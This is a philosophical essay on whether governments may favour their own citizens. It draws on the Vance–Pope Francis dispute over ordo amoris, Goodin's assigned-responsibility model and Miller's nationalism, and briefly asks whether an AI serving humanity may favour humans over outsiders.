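# Favouring one's own citizens, and whether an AI serving humanity may favour humans

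## The question and the terms it uses

Compatriot partiality means giving the interests of fellow citizens more weight than the equal interests of foreigners. Governments routinely do this when they pay pensions to their own retired people but not to poorer retired people abroad, and when they seek trade deals that benefit home industries. Most people see nothing wrong with this. Philosophers disagree about why, and to what extent, it might be justified, and a few reject it outright. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, Paul Gomberg argued in 1990 that partiality to compatriots is no more justified than racism.

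According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009), philosophers took little interest in patriotism until the 1980s, when nationalism was reviving in several parts of the world. In that decade Alasdair MacIntyre claimed, in a lecture that drew many replies, that patriotism is a central moral virtue. Defenders of partiality towards fellow citizens have since divided, roughly, into those who derive it from duties that everyone owes to everyone and those who base it on the relationship between citizens.

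### Vance, Francis and the order of love

In early 2025 the Vice President of the United States and the Pope quarrelled over this question. On 29 January JD Vance, who joined the Catholic Church in 2019, defended the Trump administration's immigration policy on Sean Hannity's Fox News programme. He said that you love your family, then your neighbour, then your community, then your fellow citizens, and after that you can turn to the rest of the world. He called this a Christian concept and added that it did not mean hating people outside one's borders. ChurchLeaders' *Was What Vance Told Hannity About Immigration Actually a ‘Christian Concept’?* quotes him at length. When Rory Stewart, a former British Conservative MP, objected online, Vance told him to look up *ordo amoris*, Latin for "order of love", an idea that goes back to Augustine and that Thomas Aquinas developed. He also asked whether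 Stewart really thought he owed a stranger thousands of miles away what he owed his own children. The Federalist's *J.D. Vance Is Right* (2025), an opinion piece supporting Vance, reproduces the exchange.

Pope Francis answered on 10 February in a letter to the American bishops, *Letter of the Holy Father Francis to the Bishops* (Francis, 2025). He wrote that Christians find the true *ordo amoris* in the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller rescues a wounded stranger, and that Christian love is not "a concentric expansion of interests". He did not name Vance, but the American bishops' news service, in USCCB's *Religious freedom, migration on agenda as Vance meets Cardinal Parolin*, treated the letter as a response to the Fox interview.

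Francis accepted that a nation has a right to defend itself and to keep its communities safe from people who have committed violent or serious crimes, and that a policy may regulate migration in an orderly way. He objected to the mass deportation of people who had left home because of extreme poverty, persecution or environmental ruin, and to any policy that comes about through "the privilege of some and the sacrifice of others".

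Vance replied on 28 February at the National Catholic Prayer Breakfast. He said the letter had surprised him and called himself a "baby Catholic" who would not always get the faith right, but he withdrew nothing of substance, according to Religion News Service's *At Catholic prayer breakfast, Vance seeks to tone down tensions* (2025). The argument continued after Francis died that April. In January 2026 the Vatican newspaper ran excerpts from an article by the Jesuit biblical scholar Jean-Pierre Sonnet, who denied that the order of love is a descending series of obligations. His conclusion, translated in Catholic Culture's *Vatican newspaper enters discussion of ordo amoris* (2026), describes a movement back and forth between the neighbour close by and the one far away. Vance was still calling the Vatican's views on immigration "troubling" in the summer of 2026, according to *JD Vance to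 Pope Leo XIV* in Letters from Leo, a newsletter critical of him. He wanted Church leaders to think also of the native-born factory worker whose wages, in his view, immigration had destroyed.

This is partly a dispute about Christian doctrine, which a secular argument can leave alone, and partly a dispute about governments, in which the two men were to some extent addressing different questions. Vance was defending a ranking of obligations. Few people deny that a father owes more to his own children than to a distant stranger, but Vance extended this to the state without the argument needed to show that a state stands to its citizens as a father stands to his children. Francis did reject the picture of love spreading outward in circles, but most of his letter concerned what a government was doing to the people in the outermost circle.

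### The basic terms

A general duty is a duty we owe to every person simply as a person. Suppose you are sitting in a bar and see someone slip poison into the drink of the woman beside you. Only you are in a position to warn her, but you owe her the warning because she is a person, and anyone else who saw the same thing from your seat would owe it too. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which calls such duties "natural duties".

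A special duty is one we owe only to some people, because of a relation or a role. If you promise a friend that, whenever he reaches for a drink, you will remind him he has given up alcohol for Lent, you have a duty to do so, but a stranger at the next table does not. Your promise is part of the basic explanation of the duty, so the stranger would not have it however easily he could remind your friend.

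Philosophers describe the difference in terms of agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. If Mary would enjoy a good dinner, anyone who could buy her one has some reason to do so, and that reason is agent-neutral. On the ordinary view, Mary's friend Peter has a further, agent-relative reason. Paul, who is not her friend, lacks that reason however rich he is. Consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best total results, have trouble accounting for agent-relative reasons. If Peter can give his friend *x* units of benefit or a stranger *x* + 1, and nothing else is at stake, consequentialism implies that he should benefit the stranger.

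They reply that people usually do the most good by looking after those close to them, whose needs they know and who rely on them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that utilitarianism therefore supports most of the special duties that common sense accepts. But a special duty of this sort derives entirely from the general duty to do good, so it lapses whenever neglecting those people would do more good. Robert Goodin also derives special duties from general ones, treating duties to compatriots as shares of the duties everyone has to everyone.

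It is hard to show that citizenship creates a special duty that doesn't derive from a more general one. People choose to make promises, but nearly everyone gets a nationality at birth, and it is fair to ask why an accident should give a person extra obligations. John Locke answered that people who live under a government tacitly consent to it. A. John Simmons argued in 1979 that silence counts as consent only if people know they are being asked for it, know how to refuse, and can refuse without extremely bad consequences. Critics doubt that residents of a modern state meet any of these conditions, so those who defend special duties between citizens mostly look for a ground other than consent.

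Partiality is giving some people's interests more weight than the equal interests of others. For example, you are being partial if you offer the one spare seat in your car to your sister during a storm, when the man beside her at the bus stop is just as wet. Morality may permit an act of partiality or require it, and much of the argument about compatriots is about whether favouring them is permitted or required.

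A compatriot is a fellow citizen, someone who belongs to the same state. A Portuguese shopkeeper and a Portuguese bus driver are compatriots even if they have never met. Sharing a state differs from sharing a nationality in the cultural sense, meaning common ancestry, history and customs. A cultural nationality can cross borders, and the citizens of many states do not share one. An outsider is anyone whom a government or other representative affects but was not appointed to serve. When a state dams a river, a farmer downstream in the next country is an outsider to that state's decision.

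The remaining terms come from the law of trusts and agency, which covers people who act for others. A fiduciary has discretionary power over another person's interests and must use it loyally and carefully for that person, as a solicitor must when she handles the sale of a client's house. A principal is a person for whom an agent acts and whose instructions the agent follows, such as an actor who tells his agent which parts to accept. A beneficiary is a person whose interests a trustee must serve, whether or not that person gives instructions. If an aunt looks after a seven-year-old's inheritance, the child is a beneficiary, and the aunt would be wrong to spend the money on sweets if the child told her to. Citizens resemble principals when they vote, but much of the rest of the time they look more like beneficiaries.

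### May favour, must favour, may harm

People who argue about putting citizens first often confuse three claims: that a government may favour its citizens, that it must favour them, and that it may harm foreigners for their sake.

Even the mildest of these, that favouring is permissible, has to be defended against consequentialists and against critics who see it as mere group egoism. Marcia Baron's 1989 defence separates two levels of thought. In daily decisions people may consult their particular attachments, but when they step back, they ask from an impartial standpoint how far those attachments should reach. She concluded that on certain matters, and within limits, it is good for an American to put American interests first. By the same reasoning, it is good for a Cuban to put Cuban interests first. A permission justified this way applies to every country, so a government that claims it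 cannot complain when its neighbours use it too.

Showing that a government must favour its citizens takes more than showing that it may. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on patriotism suggests that Baron and Stephen Nathanson, who defends a similar "moderate patriotism", prove only that their kind of patriotism is unobjectionable and then treat it as a duty. Andrew Mason tried in 1997 to supply the missing argument. He held that citizenship is valuable in itself because it gives people equal standing in a body that shapes the conditions of their lives, and that the relationship includes a duty to give priority to fellow citizens' needs. Igor Primoratz replied with a case in which you can save only one of two strangers in mortal danger, and one happens to be your compatriot. Mason's view implies that you have at least some duty to choose the compatriot, which Primoratz finds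 implausible.

The rescue case is a good argument against a duty on private citizens to favour fellow citizens, but a weaker one against such a duty on governments. A consul with one seat left on an evacuation flight plausibly has to give it to a citizen of the country that employs her, even if a tourist with a spare seat in his car could offer it to anybody. The difference comes from her job, so an argument that partiality is required may do better to start with the duties of officials than with how citizens feel, or ought to feel, about one another.

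Neither claim implies that one may harm others. A father must feed his own children before the neighbour's, but he may not take the neighbour's food to do it. Machiavelli, however, wrote that when the safety of one's country is at stake, a citizen should pay no attention to justice or injustice, kindness or cruelty. Moderate patriots reject this. Nathanson holds that patriotism may require a person to fight for his country, but only while the war is just, and that concern for human beings in general can sometimes override concern for compatriots.

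People disagree about which acts are harms and which only withhold a benefit, and deportation is a hard case. If a migrant has no claim to remain, the state that removes him may only be ending a benefit. If it sends him back to persecution or breaks up a family, most people would call that an injury, and Francis described it that way, as damage to the dignity of the people removed. An order of love cannot settle the matter, because it could show at most that a government should care for its citizens first. Vance also needed the premise that the migrants in question had no right to be in the country, which he asserted in the same interview, as quoted in The Federalist. His case for deportation depends mostly on that premise, which concerns the rights of foreigners, and a ranking of affections does not address those rights.

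### Where a permission to favour could come from

Suppose that a government may favour its citizens. Something has to give it that permission, and there are three main candidates.

In 1982, Samuel Scheffler used the term "agent-centred prerogative" for a person's permission to favour her own projects and attachments over the impartially best outcome. For example, a woman may spend Saturday teaching her daughter to swim even if she could do more good by working an extra shift and giving away the pay. The usual explanation is that she has her own life to lead, and a morality that demanded the best result from every hour would leave her unable to do so. Since this is a permission, she may also choose to work the shift.

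Another possible justification for favouring some people is a role that others have assigned. A teacher prepares her own class for the examination and does nothing for the class in the next town, who may need the help more. She need not be fond of her pupils, and she cannot simply decide to teach the other children instead, so the role gives her a duty as well as a permission. But having a role is not enough to justify carrying it out. The commandant of a Nazi concentration camp had a role too, and it gave him no moral reason to perform its tasks. Michael Hardimon proposed that an unchosen role binds only if its holder would accept it on reflection, as a role that people ought to play. Critics reply that the merit of the role then fully explains the duty, and the imagined acceptance adds nothing. On either view, a government that appeals to its job of protecting citizens still has to explain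 why such jobs should exist, in terms it could offer to the people whom nobody protects.

The last candidate is a derived permission, which a representative has only because the person represented has it. A man bidding at an auction for a client may outbid a couple who need the house more, because the client would be permitted to outbid them herself. She may not threaten the couple to make them stop, so he may not either. If she tells him to let them have the house, he is no longer permitted to bid.

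Governments and trustees cannot simply claim the personal prerogative, because it protects a private life, which a government or a trust does not have. Officials do have private lives, but their offices exist partly to keep personal attachments out of public business. A minister who gives a contract to her brother because she loves him is corrupt, and a trustee who sells the trust's land cheaply to a friend has betrayed the beneficiary. When Vance invoked a father's duties to his own children, he invoked a kind of tie that an official has to set aside in public business. He also said that he spoke "as an American leader, but also just as an American citizen", and those two capacities may carry different permissions. Someone might answer that a country has a life of its own, with projects that run across generations; MacIntyre wrote of the nation "conceived as a project". That may be so, but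 it has to be shown, and it is much more contentious to claim that a nation's life matters morally in the way a person's does than to claim that a person's life matters.

This leaves the role and the derived permission, and the derived route has a gap. Each citizen clearly may favour her own family, friends and plans, but most of her compatriots are strangers to her. To get from her permission to a government's permission to favour all of them, one must show either that strangers who share a state may favour one another, which is the original question again, or that citizens are pooling resources that each was free to spend on herself. The pooling argument is attractive, but it covers only what the citizens were entitled to in the first place, and foreigners may dispute how much that is.

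The same question arises for artificial intelligence. An instruction to serve humanity specifies a beneficiary but does not settle what the system may do to others, who could include animals, other AI systems and, if "humanity" means the people now alive, future generations. For a system that works for one company or state, the outsiders include other people. It is doubtful at best that any AI has a private life for a prerogative to protect, so if an AI may favour those it serves, the permission probably has to come from its role or from them. If it comes from them, the system may treat outsiders only as human beings may treat them. Some theorists would rather make moral permissibility the system's goal.

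## Goodin: duties to compatriots as assigned shares of duties to everyone

If a government puts its citizens first because that is its job, it owes everyone else an explanation of why such jobs should exist. Goodin (1988) offered one in *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* He argued that everyone has duties to everyone, and that the world fulfils them better when each state takes charge of some of the people. He began with the awkward fact that the law lets a state do some things to its own citizens that it may not do to foreigners.

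### What a state may do to its own citizens

We usually assume that a special relation entitles a person to better treatment. To check this, Goodin used settled legal principles as a rough guide to settled moral opinion. He took domestic public law to indicate what a state may do to its citizens and international law to indicate what it may do to foreigners. He relied on custom rather than treaties and statutes, because custom builds up from the judgements of many people over a long time, while a few people can write a statute hastily.

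A government may take a citizen's property for public purposes if it pays compensation. If Britain needed ships to supply troops in the South Atlantic, it could requisition a British-registered ship in Dutch waters, but not a Dutch-registered ship in British waters, except in an extreme emergency. A state may conscript its citizens even if they live abroad. By a long-standing rule, it may not conscript foreigners even if they live within its borders, although the United States has conscripted foreign permanent residents. A state may also tax its citizens abroad, but not foreigners abroad on what they earn there.

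Similar rules apply to damage. A state may dam a river that lies wholly inside its territory, even if this harms its own farmers downstream, and it may let factories emit fumes that injure its own people. It may not do either if that would harm people across a border. It may also limit what a company has to pay the citizens it injures. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act capped the liability of nuclear reactor operators at $560 million. If a Chernobyl-like accident at the Fermi reactor in Detroit had spread pollution into Canada, the cap would not have limited the damages owed to Canadians under international law.

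Goodin's oddest example is the traditional rule on foreigners living in a country. A state could treat its own citizens as it pleased, but it had to treat resident foreigners by an international standard of justice, and it could not excuse mistreating them by showing that it treated its own people no better. Human rights treaties now limit how a state may treat its own citizens, but Goodin was describing the custom that applies in the absence of treaties.

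Citizens do better than foreigners in many other ways. A state must protect its citizens when they are abroad and see that they have the basic necessities of life, but it has no such legal duty to foreigners overseas unless it has signed a treaty. It may also exclude resident foreigners from voting and from public service. Americans once interpreted public service broadly enough to keep foreigners from working as dentists, undertakers or operators of pool halls. Goodin only needed to show that each group sometimes does better than the other, so he did not try to work out which does better overall.

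In what Goodin calls the magnifier model, shared citizenship simply strengthens the duties people already have to one another. The model is roughly right about duties to help, since most people think it is wrong to let a foreigner starve and worse to let a compatriot starve. But it gets duties not to harm the wrong way round. It implies that poisoning a compatriot's air is worse than poisoning a foreigner's, while the legal rules are stricter about poisoning a foreigner's.

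Saying that the relation between compatriots creates new duties doesn't explain why some of the old ones seem to get weaker, because new duties would only add to the old ones. For example, signing a lease gives a landlord a new duty to let a particular tenant live in a room.

One possible repair is to treat duties between citizens as reciprocal. If your compatriots owe you defence and hospitals, you owe them taxes and perhaps military service, and a state that demands these is only demanding what you owe. Goodin accepts that this explains taxation and conscription well, and that a long enough argument might extend it to polluted air. But it treats the country as a club for mutual benefit, and he thinks that states do not, and should not, choose their members by what they contribute.

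The legal examples defeat the claim that shared citizenship strengthens every duty, but all of them are consistent with the narrower claim that citizenship creates duties of care and a duty to share the costs. Seglow (2010), in *Associative Duties and Global Justice*, defends duties that rest on the value of a relationship, including the relationship between citizens. He accepts that duties not to harm may be weaker between compatriots, but he thinks the most important duties in a relationship are duties to help, as a parent's main duty is to bring up the child.

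These rules might reflect only the caution of governments, not moral opinion. A state that seizes Dutch ships has to deal with the Dutch government, whereas its own shipowners can only go to court. Goodin concedes that law and morality match imperfectly. Still, most people would agree on reflection that it is wrong for a government to conscript tourists, even those from a country too weak to object.

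### Dividing up the work

Goodin's own explanation, the assigned responsibility model, needs four premises:

1. Everyone has general duties to everyone else, to help them as well as not to harm them.
2. People fulfil many of these duties better if particular agents take charge of particular people.
3. Everyone has a protector of this kind, who is able and willing to do the job.
4. Each protector has enough resources for the people in its charge.

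If all of these are true, each state should look after its own citizens as its part of what everyone owes to everyone. Seven (2017) points out in *David Miller's Nationalism* that such a state is not really ranking its national obligations above its global ones, because it fulfils the global ones by fulfilling the national ones. The special duties get all of their moral force from the general duties. However, the general duties do not always determine who should do what, so some further rule has to settle that, and this rule is often arbitrary.

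A beach lifeguard illustrates how an arbitrary rule can give somebody a real duty. If a swimmer is drowning and only you can save him, the general duty of rescue falls on you. But suppose hundreds of people are on the beach, none of them closer to him or obviously a stronger swimmer than the rest. If they all swim out, they will get in each other's way, and several people may drown instead of one. It is much better if the town has appointed a lifeguard, who then has the duty to rescue him. The town presumably chose her because she swims well, but her duty comes from the appointment, so a better swimmer who happens to be on the beach does not have it.

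If the lifeguard is bad at her job, the town should replace her, but not during a rescue. While someone is drowning, everyone else should normally keep out of her way, unless she is clearly and grossly incompetent. This makes the special duty harder to set aside than it would be on a simple consequentialist view, where it lapses whenever neglecting it would do more good. On Goodin's account, people shouldn't reopen the assignment every time they think they see something better to do, although general duties can still override special ones at the margins or in exceptional circumstances. He also noticed the opposite danger, that bystanders will watch a lifeguard botch a rescue and do nothing because it isn't their job, so people need back-up duties for when the person in charge fails.

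Goodin gives several reasons for dividing up the work. Specialists do some things better, nobody can keep track of the details of a great many cases at once, and some processes, such as a child's development, seem to depend on each person having a particular champion. A hospital, for example, cares for its patients better by assigning each of them to a doctor than by having every doctor split their time equally among all the patients. Some doctors are better than others, so it matters to a patient which one she gets, but she is better off with any one of them than with a share of every doctor's time.

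Suppose a hospital has 100 patients and 10 doctors, who each have 40 hours. A doctor needs an hour to learn a case before treating it. If every doctor takes every patient, each needs 100 hours just to learn the cases, so her 40 hours run out before she treats anyone. If each doctor takes 10 patients instead, she spends 10 hours learning their cases and has 30 left, which is three hours of treatment for each patient. She does nothing for the other 90 patients, but they have no reason to complain, because another doctor is treating each of them.

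Now suppose the lists are uneven. A doctor with 30 patients spends 30 hours learning their cases and has 10 hours left, or 20 minutes for each. A doctor with two patients has 38 hours left, or 19 hours for each. If one of the 30 asks the second doctor for help, his being on somebody else's list is a poor reason to refuse. She ignored other doctors' patients because they were getting proper care, and he isn't. If 14 patients moved from the long list to the short one, both doctors would have 16, and every patient would get an hour and a half.

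The reason to correct the lists is that the hospital owes care to each patient, and 20 minutes may be too little to count as care, while the nineteenth hour probably does a patient little good. The two doctors provide 48 hours of treatment between them both before and after the change. Goodin says the case for reallocation needs no special theory of justice, since it follows from the purpose of assigning responsibility. That seems right as long as some people are getting less than the general duty requires. His argument doesn't settle whether the lists should be equal once everyone has enough, because that depends on what the general duties are, which he takes as given.

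On Goodin's view, national boundaries work like the doctors' lists, determining which officials are responsible for which people. This model accounts for the legal rules fairly well. A state is responsible for the welfare of all its citizens, so it may make some of them bear costs for the benefit of all, for example by taxing them or requisitioning a ship. It has no such responsibility for foreigners, so it should ordinarily leave them as it found them, and if it injures them, their own state may demand redress. Goodin argues that if we think of the rule about resident foreigners as a duty to help them, only his model can explain it, because the general duty to everyone persists after states have divided up the work.

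### People without a protector

Suppose a man arrives at a hospital acutely ill and a clerk forgets to put him on any doctor's list. He still has a claim to treatment, and all the doctors on the staff are responsible for him until one of them takes him on. Goodin thinks states have the same kind of responsibility, which he calls residual responsibility, for refugees, stateless people, and people whose own state is unable or unwilling to protect them.

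This responsibility belongs to all states together, so no particular state has a duty to take in a particular refugee, and each government can say that another should do it. Even so, Goodin concludes that it is never wrong for a state to give refugees a home merely because they will cost more than they contribute, and that it is wrong for a state to press its own citizens' claims strongly to the disadvantage of people who have no one to speak for them. He adds in a footnote that if states want to attend only to their own citizens, they have a duty to make sure that everyone has a competent protector, just as bathers who don't want to be responsible for rescuing each other have a duty to appoint a lifeguard.

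Goodin finds support for this in early modern law. The eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote that an exile has a right to live somewhere in the world. The exile needs the host state's permission, but the host may refuse only for good and special reasons, such as a real scarcity of resources for its existing members.

States would still have to decide which refugees each of them admits. *Reasonable impartiality and priority for compatriots* argues that liberal nationalists neglect duties that nobody has allocated, and calls for new international institutions to reassign duties that have been misallocated. Goodin's argument needs similar institutions. If no institution divides refugees among states, a government that has already admitted many can fairly ask why it should admit more, and one that has admitted none can ask the same question to avoid admitting any.

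This has some bearing on the quarrel between Vance and Francis. Many of the migrants Francis described had fled persecution or extreme poverty, which suggests that their own governments had failed to protect them. On Goodin's account, an American official cannot justify sending these people away merely by saying that Americans come first, because his permission to put Americans first depends on other people having protectors too. The official could still argue that the United States has done its share and that other countries should do theirs, but he would then have to say what a fair share is.

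### States with too little to work with

Goodin thinks that many states are like the doctor with 30 patients, responsible for protecting people without having the means to do it. If some states have been assigned many more people than they have the resources to care for, the world should either reorganise those states or assist them. Helping them is right even when it doesn't benefit the helpers' own citizens, because a state's special responsibility for its citizens comes from general duties that it has towards everyone.

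The hospital can correct uneven lists in two ways, which correspond roughly to migration and aid. It can move patients to the less busy doctor, or she can spend some of her hours on her colleague's patients. If she does, she has to use an hour to learn each new case, much as an outside agency has to learn about a country before it can run a clinic there. Sending medicines or money requires less local knowledge, provided that the local government is competent and honest. If it steals the money, outsiders may do better to spend the time learning about the country.

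Some critics thought Goodin's proposal to reorganise states had an absurd consequence, that a very poor state might volunteer to become the colony of a rich one. He replied that his model would justify this only if the people of the poor state cared little about governing themselves and the colonial power really did protect and promote their interests. Anyone who finds the idea absurd presumably thinks at least one of these conditions is false, in which case the model doesn't justify it either.

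Another worry is that residual responsibility would be too demanding for individuals. Suppose a well-off Swedish couple know that the welfare state will feed their children if they do not. It seems to follow that they should send all the family's food to starving people abroad, whom no one else will feed. Goodin answers that one of our more important back-up duties is to organise politically, so that our community as a whole meets its responsibilities, and that we need not always try to meet them alone. This seems a sensible reply about the Swedish children, whom the state would look after less well than their parents do. It is less helpful on how much the couple should give if political action fails, as it often does.

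Goodin concludes that if responsibilities were assigned well, giving priority to compatriots would be the best way to fulfil our general duties. But he thinks the present assignment is very imperfect, and that in the present world it is "often—perhaps ordinarily—wrong" to give compatriots priority.

Even some people who reject Goodin's model agree with him about the rich. In *The Limits of National Partiality*, McMahan traces Goodin's kind of argument to the eighteenth-century philosopher William Paley, who wrote that the world goes better if each man looks after his own family and business than if he looks after his neighbour's, which he would manage with less knowledge and success. McMahan accepts that this is generally true but thinks affluent people today are an exception. They know that the very poor need food and medicine, and they can provide these through organisations such as Oxfam,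 so they are better placed to help than the poor people's own families and compatriots.

Still, "ordinarily wrong" may be stronger than the argument supports. The doctor with two patients ought to do more for her colleague's patients, but she should go on treating her own two, and she may know their cases better than anyone. Similarly, a rich state could run its schools and pensions as before and pay for much more abroad. How often such a state would be wrong to put its own citizens first depends on how many states are failing their people, how badly, and how much good outside help would do. Goodin asserts that the assignment is bad without trying to measure any of this. We can still use his model to judge particular policies, by asking whether the people who lose out have someone else who can look after them.

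### Three objections

David Miller, who thinks that nationality matters in itself, objected that if the aim were to meet everyone's needs by dividing up the work, it would make no sense to put the well-off in charge of the well-off and the badly off in charge of the badly off. Goodin replied in a footnote that this is a criticism of existing boundaries from within his model, not of the model itself.

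I think the reply is fair. Showing that doctors' patient lists are uneven doesn't show that hospitals should do without lists. But many people want a justification of the priority that governments actually give their citizens, and Goodin justifies this priority only for a world in which everyone has a capable protector. Someone who is confident that rich states may spend as they now do has to find another argument or become less confident.

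The second objection is that nobody assigned the Danes to Denmark. Many of the world's borders came from wars, treaties and royal marriages, and the people who drew them were rarely trying to find the best protector for each inhabitant. Goodin admits that most assignments result from historical accident and convention. A specific agency, such as the United Nations Trusteeship Council, has only occasionally assigned a people to a state. He thinks this doesn't matter, because the duty comes from the assignment and not from the reasons behind it.

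This is partly right. The British drive on the left because of a historical accident, but it is still a good idea to do so in Britain. Likewise, a Danish official should pay Danish pensions even if Denmark's borders are an accident, because somebody has to pay them and everyone knows whose job it is. However, a town appoints its lifeguard to save swimmers, so we have some reason to expect that she can. We have no such reason to trust an assignment that resulted from a series of wars, so we have to check how well it works. The accidents that gave people a state also gave some states much more wealth than others. Similarly, a patient who is on the short list by luck has a claim to a doctor, but it is harder to see why she has a claim to all 19 hours.

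The last objection is that the model misdescribes what it is like to have a special duty. McMahan asks whether any parents could believe that they have special responsibilities to their own children simply as a matter of "administrative efficiency". Parents who believed this would have to accept that these responsibilities would end if another arrangement were better for children in general, even if it were worse for their own. He thinks such a theory requires the right acts for the wrong reasons.

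Abizadeh and Gilabert (2008), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, reconstruct Samuel Scheffler's more general version of this argument. If you value a friendship for its own sake, you already see yourself as having responsibilities to your friend, without deriving them from your duties to humanity. A theory that treats these responsibilities only as efficient means to a good result therefore leaves out part of the value of friendship. Abizadeh and Gilabert accept this point against Goodin but deny that it conflicts with the equal worth of all persons. They say friendship is valuable for its own sake, but only when it is part of human well-being, so an abusive relationship doesn't have this value and doesn't create the duties.

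Goodin replies that such arguments work best for close relationships. Perhaps people do need personal attachments to have a sense of who they are, but he thinks this gives very weak support, if any, to partiality between people who merely share a nationality. He grants that if people enjoy helping others of their own kind, we have a reason to draw boundaries that put them together, because they will help one another better. But national feeling would then be a reason to assign the responsibility in a certain way, not the source of the responsibility.

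This seems a good answer where officials are concerned. A consul or a pensions clerk can reasonably think of the people she serves as her share of a larger task, though it would be strange for a mother to think of her daughter as her share of the world's children. Goodin mostly has officials in mind. When he writes about what "we" owe to foreigners, he means the community acting through its sovereign representatives.

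The answer is less convincing about citizens themselves. Suppose a foreign government offered to run Portugal's hospitals and pensions, and could do it slightly better than the Portuguese do. Goodin could advise the Portuguese to refuse if they have a strong interest in governing themselves. But many of them would also feel that they owed it to one another to look after their own sick and old, and that handing over the work would neglect that duty, however well the foreigners did it. Miller thinks they would be right. According to Seven, he holds that such duties "stem directly from our understanding of the relationship", and he counts nationality among the relationships that can create them.

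## Miller: nations as ethical communities

In *On Nationality* (1995), Miller argues for what he calls ethical particularism, which treats relations between people as part of the basic subject matter of ethics, so that a duty can attach directly to being someone's sister or fellow national. Portuguese people may feel that they owe it to one another to look after their own sick and old without first working out what would be best for the world, and Miller thinks moral reasoning can legitimately start there. Ethical universalists such as Goodin hold that every special duty must follow from principles that give everyone equal weight. Miller's article *The Ethical Significance of Nationality* appeared just before Goodin's in a 1988 issue of the journal *Ethics*, and Miller later contrasted his own position with Goodin's.

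Miller finds universalism unrealistic because it seems to require people to reason as if they had no attachments. Seven thinks this is unfair to Goodin, whose general principles justify special duties without requiring anyone to calculate from those principles every day.

### Nations and states

A state is a set of institutions that makes and enforces law over a territory. A nation, in Miller's sense, is a community of people who believe they belong together. They share a history, a public culture and a connection to a particular territory, and they act together as a body. Because a nation depends on what its members believe about one another, sorting people by race or language could not identify the world's nations.

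"Compatriot" can mean a fellow national or a fellow citizen, and the two can differ. A Kurdish citizen of Turkey may share a nationality with Kurds in Iraq but only citizenship with Turks in Istanbul. Brighouse and Swift point out in *Legitimate partiality, parents and patriots* that this ambiguity makes it easy to defend one relationship with the merits of the other. Miller's argument is about fellow nationals, but he uses it to support what states do for their citizens.

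### Three conditions for a special duty

Miller (2005) argues in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* that an attachment creates special duties if the relationship is valuable in itself, it is not inherently unjust, and the duties are an integral part of it.

Friendship meets all three conditions. A friend may lend you tools and drive you to the airport, but the friendship has a value beyond these services. Friends also have duties to each other, and someone who recognised no duty to help you when you were in trouble would not really be your friend. By contrast, two people who take the same train every morning may be glad to see each other, but either could refuse the other a loan without being a worse fellow passenger. Finally, two friends may rob a bank together, but friendship itself does not require them to wrong anyone. A criminal gang does require this, so its members have no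 moral duty of loyalty to it, however strongly they feel one.

Miller thinks nations pass the same tests. Many people would regret the disappearance of their nation even if they stayed as safe and rich as before, which suggests they value it for more than its benefits. He accepts that people can be wrong to value something, but he thinks critics have to show that they are wrong in this case. In a passage that Brighouse and Swift quote, he writes that those who dismiss an available national identity miss "the opportunity to place their individual lives in the context of a collective project".

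The duties are integral to a nation because its members count as a nation partly by recognising special obligations to one another. If they recognised none, they would only be people with the same passport. A nation therefore easily meets the condition that the duties be integral, since they are nearly part of its definition, but it becomes harder to show that a given state's population is a nation. What the duties require depends on the public culture, which members can debate and change. One nation may decide that its members owe each other medical care, while another leaves most of it to private insurance.

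As for injustice, nations have committed terrible crimes, but Miller thinks that sharing a nationality does not in itself involve wronging anybody.

He adds that national feeling has practical benefits. People are more willing to pay taxes for strangers' hospitals if they trust those strangers and think of them as their own people, and this trust also helps democracy. But these benefits come only if people value the nation for its own sake. Similarly, a man who visited his mother only because family ties lengthen life would probably get little out of the visits.

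Miller's view differs from Goodin's, though the two may sound similar. If an international body reassigned responsibility for Portuguese pensions to Denmark, then on Miller's view the Portuguese would still owe one another what fellow nationals owe, because the change would not make Danes and Portuguese one nation.

### What nations owe to foreigners

Miller does not think that special duties cancel general ones. Nations must treat foreigners fairly when they deal with them, and they must respect everyone's human rights. He divides the duty to respect human rights into four, which differ in how strongly they compete with justice at home:

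1. A duty not to violate anyone's basic rights. This is strict, and a nation may not break it even to gain a large benefit for its own members.
2. A duty to provide the resources people need for their basic rights. Here a nation may give its own members' interests extra weight.
3. A duty to protect people when others threaten their rights. Extra weight for members is permissible here too.
4. A duty to help people whose rights are unmet because those responsible for them have failed. This is comparatively weak, and it generally comes after social justice at home.

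Suppose a government could save the lives of 100 citizens by building a clinic in a neglected region. If it can pay for the clinic only by letting a state factory run without filters, and the fumes would kill ten poor villagers in a valley across the border, then under the first duty it may not do so, although the clinic would save ten times as many people.

Suppose an earthquake hits the valley, and the money for the clinic could buy emergency medicine for the villagers instead. Since the fourth duty deals with other people's failures, the second presumably covers a disaster that is nobody's fault. Miller gives no figure for the extra weight, but if a citizen's life counts double, the clinic scores 200. The government may then build it if the medicine would save 150 villagers, but should send the medicine if it would save 300. The same calculation applies if the danger comes from a militia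 and the money would pay for troops to stop it, except that the government must also count the risk to its soldiers.

In the last case, the villagers are dying because their own officials stole the money for clean water. Spending the clinic money on them would save 300 lives, but for Miller the duty to help them is the weakest kind, so the government is probably permitted to build the clinic. Goodin, by contrast, would give outsiders a residual responsibility for the villagers.

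Miller gives his reasons for the difference in an exchange with Nils Holtug, a critic who defends global equality. In *The cosmopolitan strikes back* (2011), a review of Miller's later book on global justice, Holtug suggested that if everyone's suffering is equally bad, each of us has a reason of fixed strength to relieve it. In *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, Miller imagined that a donation would feed Ismail, a malnourished man in a refugee camp in Mogadishu. Before deciding how strong his reason to donate was, Miller would want to know how Ismail came to be there, whether others were likely to help, and whether any of them had a special obligation to him.

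These seem the right questions to ask about who should pay first. If rich countries always replaced stolen money, officials would have less to fear from stealing it. But a villager without clean water did not choose her officials' dishonesty, and it is hard to see why their theft should weaken her claim on everyone else. It would be more natural to say that her government owes her the water, that outsiders may try to recover the cost from it, and that in the meantime she has as strong a claim on outsiders as an earthquake victim has.

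Brock (2008), in *What do we owe others as a matter of global justice*, objects that Miller leaves unclear how strong the positive duties are, including how they compare with a nation's duties to secure its own members' civil, political and social rights. The example supports her objection, because it gives an answer only by using an invented weight of two, and a nationalist who preferred a weight of 50 could also claim to be weighing foreigners' interests.

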